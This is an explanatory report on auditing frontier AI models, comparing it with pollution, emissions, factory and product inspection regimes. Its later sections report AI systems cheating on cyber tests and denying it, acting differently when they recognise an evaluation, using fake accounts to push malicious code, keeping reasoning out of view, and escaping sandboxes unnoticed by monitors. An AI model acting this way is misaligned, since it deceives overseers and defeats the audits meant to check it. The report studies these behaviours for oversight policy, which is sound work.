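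Financial auditors and credit raters also have a long record of failures to learn from. When companies correct their accounts or borrowers default, often within a few years, people can see which opinions were wrong. A researcher could build a similar record for a hiring tool by comparing its scores with how well people later did in the job, though nobody would know how the rejected applicants would have done. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and waiting for them to happen would be too dangerous a way to test auditors.

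The third support is investors who know when they have lost money and can sue over it. A rejected job applicant may never learn that biased software was the reason. Victims of a catastrophe would know they had been harmed, but the company might be unable to pay them, and the federal draft would protect licensed auditors from nearly all such lawsuits. Shareholders in an AI company could sue over their own losses, but an unsafe model can harm many people without costing shareholders anything.

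Researchers may also find AI auditors harder to study than financial auditors. DeFond and Lennox needed public audit opinions, inspection results and corrections of accounts. Illinois will publish redacted audit reports but has no inspections to compare them with. California's IVOs will not have to tell the state what they found, and the federal draft would keep individual reports secret. A government using any of these schemes might not be able to tell, ten years later, whether the audits had done any good.

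AI auditing has one advantage over financial auditing, which is that there are so few frontier developers. The PCAOB's 2025 budget of about $400 million came to roughly $500,000 for each audit that its inspectors sampled. The $100 million a year in the federal draft for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would come to more than $8 million per audit if six developers each had two audits a year. Both sums also cover other work. The Center could afford to examine every audit closely, if it could hire people who understood the tests. The PCAOB can recruit from a large profession of experienced accountants, while the Center would compete for staff with the companies whose models it oversees.

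## What do studies of safety and environmental inspection show?

Most of the evidence on financial auditing comes from rule changes that happened to reach some firms before others, but there is an experiment on pollution auditing. In 2009, four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half the eligible factories in two regions. They left the rest under the old rules.

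### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly audit. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure wastewater and chimney emissions, and report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The board recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for filing false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

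Gujarat already licensed auditors and required rotation, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the board gave the reports only a cursory look because it thought them unreliable. Factories under the old rules said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required samples and laboratory work cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

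The new arrangement had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor by lot, and the factory had to use it.
- *Central payment.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
- *Backchecks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings at the same spot without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
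- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The trial covered 473 factories, 233 of them under the new arrangement. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

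The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded it, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. False figures attract the least attention in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

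The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at factories that had not hired it, so the change came from better incentives rather than better auditors. Some cheating continued. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

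About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new arrangement (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). The fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's enforcement, which gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of the cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

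The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for much of it. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Around three in ten factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the new rules did not clearly change that.

The researchers applied the parts as a package because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. The parts also depend on one another. With backchecks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win its next client. With random assignment alone, the old price would not cover the cost of sampling. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative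 to the comparison group, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

The backchecks made exposure (*p* in the honesty condition) much more likely. If each factory has an independent 20 percent chance of a backcheck and an auditor invents readings at ten factories, there is an 89 percent chance that a college will recheck at least one of them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

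In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of when they wrote, the audited party hired the auditor directly. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the evaluation, Gujarat's pollution board changed this in January 2015 by introducing random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique published by Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that in the longer run the people doing the backchecks might start to collude with the auditors.

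### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and lets drivers choose among them. It also fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. They make far more money from repairs than from tests, and a driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year.

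*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 of these facilities between 2007 and 2010. It adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of a facility raised the chance of a pass by roughly 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, one more rival meant that about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

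Garages do not choose their locations at random, and drivers in crowded districts might look after their cars better, which could explain higher pass rates there. A comparison with facilities that test only their own fleets, such as police cars or telephone vans, makes that explanation less likely. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

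The other comparison is between cars whose tests were easier and harder to cheat. Cars built since 1996 have a computer that records faults. A mechanic can erase the record, but the computer then shows that some of its self-checks have not yet run. The state let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two missing checks and newer cars with only one. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The cars' age may explain part of the difference, but the slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the room for leniency.

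In 2010 New York officials made almost 7,000 open and undercover inspections of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still made garages more lenient, and the effect was about four times as strong at garages in their first year as at established ones. Hadfield and Clark expect new private regulators to enter the market with better methods, but a newcomer with no clients also has the most to gain from being lenient. However, AI auditors would be free to compete on price, which the garages were not, and the study does not show how much leniency would remain if garages could do so.

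### Who pays the factory auditor?

Clothing, toy and electronics brands pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and sometimes make the supplier pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, such as blocked exits or unpaid wages.

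Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. All-male teams reported fewer violations than mixed or all-female teams. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

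Auditors' training seems to have mattered at least as much as who paid for the audit. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams reported only about 0.6 fewer violations when the factory paid.

Nobody did backchecks in these factories, so a lower count could mean that there was less to find. This is less of a worry because the brands usually decided who would pay, and the auditing company said in interviews that the decision did not depend on a factory's record. The effect is also much smaller than in Gujarat, probably because the auditing company had to satisfy the brands too, and they chose which factories to audit and wanted to know about problems.

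A count of violations also doesn't show whether the most important one is present. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors said met a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, in 2012, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### Inspectors who work for the government

Some workplace safety agencies choose some of the workplaces they inspect at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of an inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection, though the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell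 by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the lottery but were not selected. They instead chose a comparison group by industry, region and size. For that reason, a US Department of Labor review, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

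The same three researchers later obtained the full records of a federal lottery covering 13,251 dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, each inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 percent over roughly four years, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, reports a 9 percent reduction over five years, or 2.4 fewer injuries per inspection. The longer period probably explains some of the gap. Inspectors also later visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces, and the lower estimate does not adjust for that.

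An inspection cost the government around $3,400, so even the lower estimate looks like good value. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. A regulator would still need some random visits, because targeted ones cannot show how common a problem is. None of this research compares public inspectors with private ones. It shows that inspectors who can impose penalties make workplaces safer, but private auditors without that power may not have the same effect.

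### Breast implants, airliners and electrical goods

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to some 300,000 women around the world. From about 2001 it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, the private organisation that checked it under EU law. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told the police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French health inspectors found the industrial gel in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

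TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its own job was to check documents and the quality system, not the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general legal duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that a device was unsafe. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. PIP chose and paid its auditor, but an auditor with no interest in the fee could have made the same eight visits and found nothing. The EU now requires notified bodies to inspect makers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

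Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a company's staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A new control system could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the system much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

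House investigators later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the respondents who did this work for the FAA, 39 percent perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the system, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. The Boeing employees who did the FAA's checks were less independent than any outside audit firm would be. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became steadily safer, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. In this case the FAA also lacked information, and nobody outside Boeing had repeated the critical safety analysis for the stronger version of the system.

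Electrical goods are the encouraging case. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires approval from a recognised private laboratory for most electrical equipment in workplaces. About 20 laboratories compete for this work, including UL, the best known. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory, which must be independent of the companies whose products it tests. The laboratory tests a sample against a published standard, then returns to the factory, usually without notice, to confirm that the company is still making the same product. OSHA audits the laboratories and can withdraw its recognition.

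This system has run since 1988 without a scandal on the scale of PIP, even though the auditee pays the laboratory. Nobody has measured how many fires it prevents, and the laboratories are not the only reason for this record. Insurers, shops and local building inspectors want to see a laboratory's mark, and people can sue over a faulty heater. An electrical fire also tends to leave evidence of what caused it.

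The laboratories still need to know what to test for. Shops sold large numbers of hoverboards in 2015, before any standard covered their whole electrical system. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 52 hoverboard fires in less than three months, and UL published requirements for the boards early in 2016.

### Designs that recur

PIP and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed, so they cannot show how often private inspection fails or which change would have prevented the failures. The Gujarat trial can show that changing private auditors' incentives made them more honest, at least for one package of measures in one industry. The emissions and factory studies are stronger evidence than the two failures because they cover thousands of businesses, but weaker than the trial because they rely on statistical adjustment to make the comparisons fair.

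Surprise checks of the factory or product itself, not just the paperwork, have the broadest support. They were part of the Gujarat package, the electrical laboratories use them, and the EU added them after the PIP scandal. Real penalties also appear in more than one case. The Gujarat factories that cleaned up were those the board was likely to punish, and the workplace inspectors could issue fines.

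The case for not letting companies choose their own auditors is strong in Gujarat but not universal, because electrical laboratories manage without that rule. Their customers and insurers want strict tests, the laboratories have a published standard to apply, and people notice failures. Independent assignment matters more where these conditions are missing, as they were in Gujarat, and frontier AI meets few of them.

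Some writers on AI draw similar conclusions. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns that it could cause delays and that an appointed auditor might still sell the company other services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds proposals for public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest and for waiting periods before auditors may take jobs with companies they have audited.

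Gujarat had an advantage because dozens of firms already did this work and more auditors volunteered each year than the trial could use. A lottery among two or three frontier AI auditors would still stop a developer from choosing its auditor, but each firm would expect to audit the same developers again, as it would under rotation.

### Why smoke is easier to measure than a model

A backcheck can expose a dishonest auditor only if two honest people would get about the same answer. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures at the same outlet, and the law gave the limit in milligrams, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of cheating. Two honest teams testing whether a model gives useful help with a weapon could get different answers just because they tried different prompts or spent different amounts of time.

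Pollution was also common. More than 40 percent of the colleges' readings at factories under the old rules were over the limit, so a few visits were enough to find it. By contrast, if an AI model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 test conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and they would have to resemble the ones in which it occurs.

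Companies can change their behavior during an inspection. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory manager could run the filters harder that day. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes devices in Volkswagen's cars that could detect a test and change how the cars ran. Measurements from cars on ordinary roads were much more reliable than the laboratory tests.

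An AI model might also behave better when it detects a test, even if no one at the company intended it to. Studying the model in ordinary use would be the equivalent of the road test, but an outsider cannot do this independently. The records of what the model does for real customers belong to the developer and the businesses that use it, so the auditor has to ask the audited company for them.

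## What can an auditor of AI verify?

How much an auditor can verify about an AI company depends on what the company or the law requires the auditor to check. An auditor can compare the date on an approval form with a model's release date in minutes, but there may not yet be anyone who can say with confidence whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Four objects of an audit

A developer might make four claims about a new model: a senior executive reviewed the biological-weapons tests before release; a filter blocks dangerous questions about biology; the model scored 20 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which trained biologists score 50 percent; and the remaining risk that the model will help someone make a weapon is acceptably low.

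*Whether the company followed its own procedures* is usually the easiest thing to verify. Here the evidence is the executive's signed and dated approval. The review left a record, so two competent auditors would probably agree on whether it happened. But a company can backdate a form, and an executive can sign one without reading the results, so a careful auditor also interviews the people involved.

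Verifying *whether internal controls work* takes more effort, because a company can switch on a filter as promised and the filter can still miss most attacks. The auditor could send 2,000 disguised questions to the released product and count how many get through. The count is good evidence of how well the controls stop attackers as skilled as the auditor's staff, but weaker evidence for more skilled attackers.

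*Whether the model behaves as claimed in tests* is even harder to verify. The auditor can rerun the original test with the same questions and scoring. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that reruns can expose mistakes in the original test or scores that shift with small changes in wording. The results are unlikely to match exactly because a model's answers vary between runs. A rerun also cannot show whether the test measured the right thing, so the Forum recommends a separate review of the method. A reviewer might check whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

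*Whether the remaining risk is acceptable* is the hardest question for an auditor to answer. The main evidence is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. An auditor can look for gaps and unstated assumptions in it, but company records can't confirm some assumptions, such as that a terrorist group would give up after 100 failed attempts to get past the filter. The answer also depends on how much risk the public should bear, which an auditor has no special authority to decide.

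This order has exceptions. The hiring tool's behaviour is easier to check than many controls, because the 80 percent rule specifies what to measure. Illinois mostly has its auditors check procedures and controls, while the draft Great American AI Act would require auditors to judge the remaining risk.

Buck distinguishes between producing facts and analysing what they imply, and doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills are so different. For example, the people who attack the filter don't have to work for the firm that judges the safety case.

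### Grades of access

Anyone can type questions into a released model and read the answers. This is enough to find crude failures, but a refusal is hard to interpret. The model may lack the dangerous knowledge, it may have been trained not to share that knowledge, or a separate filter may have stopped the answer.

With *black-box access*, an auditor sends the model questions through the developer's programming interface but cannot see inside it. The developer can make this much more useful by allowing large numbers of questions, offering several versions of the model and letting the auditor turn the filters off. The developer can also provide a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse requests. If that version cannot explain how to make a weapon either, the model probably lacks the knowledge and is not just refusing to share it.

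Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *chain of thought*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos Preview with what the model told users about its work. In tests where the model was continuing an act of sabotage, the two conflicted in 65 percent of cases, against 5 to 8 percent for two other Anthropic models. An auditor who saw only what the model told users could easily have thought the work was harmless.

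*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. *White-box access* gives the auditor a full view, including the training data and the *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. The auditor can then search for internal signs of hidden abilities. The auditor can also retrain the model to test how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. Some developers may allow this without handing over the weights.

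To find out whether an executive read the test results, an auditor needs to see internal records and talk to staff, because even full access to the model's weights wouldn't show this. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists approval emails, incident reports, board minutes and records of computing use as sources of evidence, along with interviews and even casual conversations with employees.

An auditor can also use computing records to find models that the company has not mentioned. Suppose a developer's chips could have performed 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year, and its records account for 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them. The missing 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> is twice the Illinois threshold for a frontier model. Idle chips might explain the gap, but the auditor would have good reason to ask about it.

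### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out the most detailed scheme for matching an auditor's conclusions to the access the auditor has. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, led the paper. Its 48 contributors include Dean Ball, Bri Treece of Fathom, and people from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that already test models and would probably gain work if developers adopted the scheme.

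The scheme covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended harm by a model, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm to users from their relationship with an AI system, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. When the contributors checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents, it covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm.

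They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. A developer may protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a stronger internal model with fewer safeguards. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but give the same help in harmless-looking pieces across several. Even if the public interface is secure, thieves may be able to reach the model's weights by another route.

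The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level includes the access of the ones below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | What a reader may conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
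| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; staff interviews | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
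| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, but readers could easily mistake it for a safety grade. An audit could have a high assurance level even if the company's safeguards were very poor, because the auditor could be highly confident that they were poor.

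The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so money is probably not the main obstacle. In January the contributors considered AAL-4 infeasible with the technology then available and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

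The levels available now therefore assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor. By the paper's own account, AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

Buck criticises the paper for not distinguishing between producing facts and analysing evidence, and suspects that outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts during the most dangerous period. The scheme's higher levels depend on auditors gathering far more of their own evidence. If the company supplies most of the facts, as Buck suggests, the quality of an audit will depend heavily on how well outsiders can check them.

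An auditor can check a developer's reported test results by rerunning a sample of them. Suppose a developer ran 200 safety tests and misreported 10 of them. An auditor who reruns 20 at random has a 66 percent chance of picking at least one of the false results. If the developer misreported only the most important test, the chance falls to 10 percent. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors more commonly rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. That approach would probably catch a false result on the most important test, though an auditor should add some random picks so the developer cannot predict the whole sample.

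### What tests leave out

A test covers a tiny part of what people will do with a model. Even if an auditor runs 30,000 realistic conversations and finds no fault, the true fault rate could still be about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 faults daily.

Tests of dangerous abilities are also limited because they can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If the auditor's experts fail to get a working cyberattack out of a model, someone with more time or better prompts might still succeed.

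Scores can also overstate what a model can do. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An auditor therefore has to check how a model reached its answers before relying on the score, and keep the test questions out of the developer's training data.

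Models also change after an audit. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. An accurate audit report from April saying that Mythos could not do this would have been out of date by mid-May. A developer can change a model's behaviour even without retraining it, by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter.

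Some problems appear only with long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring that use. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but should not be the main means of control.

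*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more frequent checks on the things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and monitor the live system automatically. A certificate would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed materially, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. Auditors will spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, and a certificate could stay valid after the system has changed substantially if it is too high.

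### When a model recognises a test

On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave the detailed figures.

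In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told about a monitor.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic has tried to measure when that suspicion affects behaviour. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal workings and an AI judge scored the findings. The judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether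 this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

That gap makes good results hard to interpret. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An auditor who saw only the better scores could not tell which explanation was right.

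Bad results are easier to use than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

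Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if faulty models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious fault, and that sound models always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of faulty models, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the test catches only 20 percent, because most faulty models recognise it and behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17 percent.

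An auditor could try to measure how a model's behavior changes when it considers that it may be in a test, by giving it the same task with more and fewer signs of one. But if the model considers this in 96 percent of runs, 1,000 runs will include only about 40 in which it does not.

### Reasoning that no longer appears on the page

The chain of thought is often how researchers discover that a model has recognised a test or plans to cheat. An auditor has less to read when a model can do more of its work without writing it down. AISI measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

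AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has not reported how often models leave such content out in ordinary use, without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the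 most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. White-box methods could eventually give auditors another source of evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report published in May, drew on interviews with 25 experts. It found that some companies were starting to use simple versions of these methods, but that the methods were not yet mature enough to make up for what auditors were losing. It also warned that models changing their behaviour when tested already threatened the validity of some audits.

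### Looking at secrets

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of the information auditors want. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. A description of a filter could help people get around it, and the answer key to a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself be dangerous. Privacy law protects some training data, and export rules can bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. An auditor who also works for a rival could pass on a developer's ideas. But a careless developer can cite the same reasons to hide its mistakes.

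Other industries have ways to show secrets to a few people. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar arrangements for AI. Auditors would work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and each would see only some of the secrets. Auditors who leaked information would face lawsuits and professional penalties.

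The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. A secure system should therefore hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that does both, using protected areas of computer chips, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Companies can also use redaction to remove embarrassing findings along with those that are dangerous to publish. Illinois lets the developer make the first redactions. The paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove.

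The paper proposes that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This rule would stop a developer from benefiting by withholding evidence, if the auditor was willing to risk losing the client. Financial auditors can already qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they cannot get enough evidence.

### What an audit may honestly claim

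Audits can be useful despite these limits. Even an AAL-1 audit can find a safeguard that fails basic attacks, and an AAL-2 audit can expose careless work and selective reporting of results, which are both common. A developer that expects an outsider to rerun its tests also has a reason to run them properly.

Auditors have to word their conclusions to match the evidence, though. In the paper's sample AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports only that, in a three-week evaluation through the developer's interface, it found "no evidence" that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, an auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure, but neither the AAL-1 nor the AAL-2 conclusion would mean that the model is safe.

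Bogen recommends that auditors disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they examined, and that evaluators decide before running a test what result would cause concern. An honest auditor of the imaginary developer might report that in March three biologists spent 200 hours with version 4.1, with its filter on and off, and got no help beyond what they could find in published sources. The auditor would add that the biologists did not test retrained versions, that the model's reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and that the conclusion no longer applies if the developer changes the model or the filter.

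Companies will probably shorten an auditor's conclusion to "independently audited" in their advertising, and readers may take that to promise more than it does, as visitors to websites did with TRUSTe's privacy seal. A law could require any company that advertises an audit to print the full conclusion and its main limits beside the claim.

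## Who audits AI today, and what have those audits found?

Companies can already hire accounting firms, cybersecurity assessors and specialist AI auditors to check their AI. Developers of frontier models also let a few research organisations test the models before release. Hardly any of these auditors need a government licence for the work, so their record comes from a market without the licensing that is central to Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

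### The suppliers

Nobody keeps a full count of AI auditors, and California's registry is not due until 2029. Partial counts suggest that the industry is small. For example, 15 certifiers have applied to ANAB, and researchers found 11 auditors behind the published audits of hiring software in New York City.

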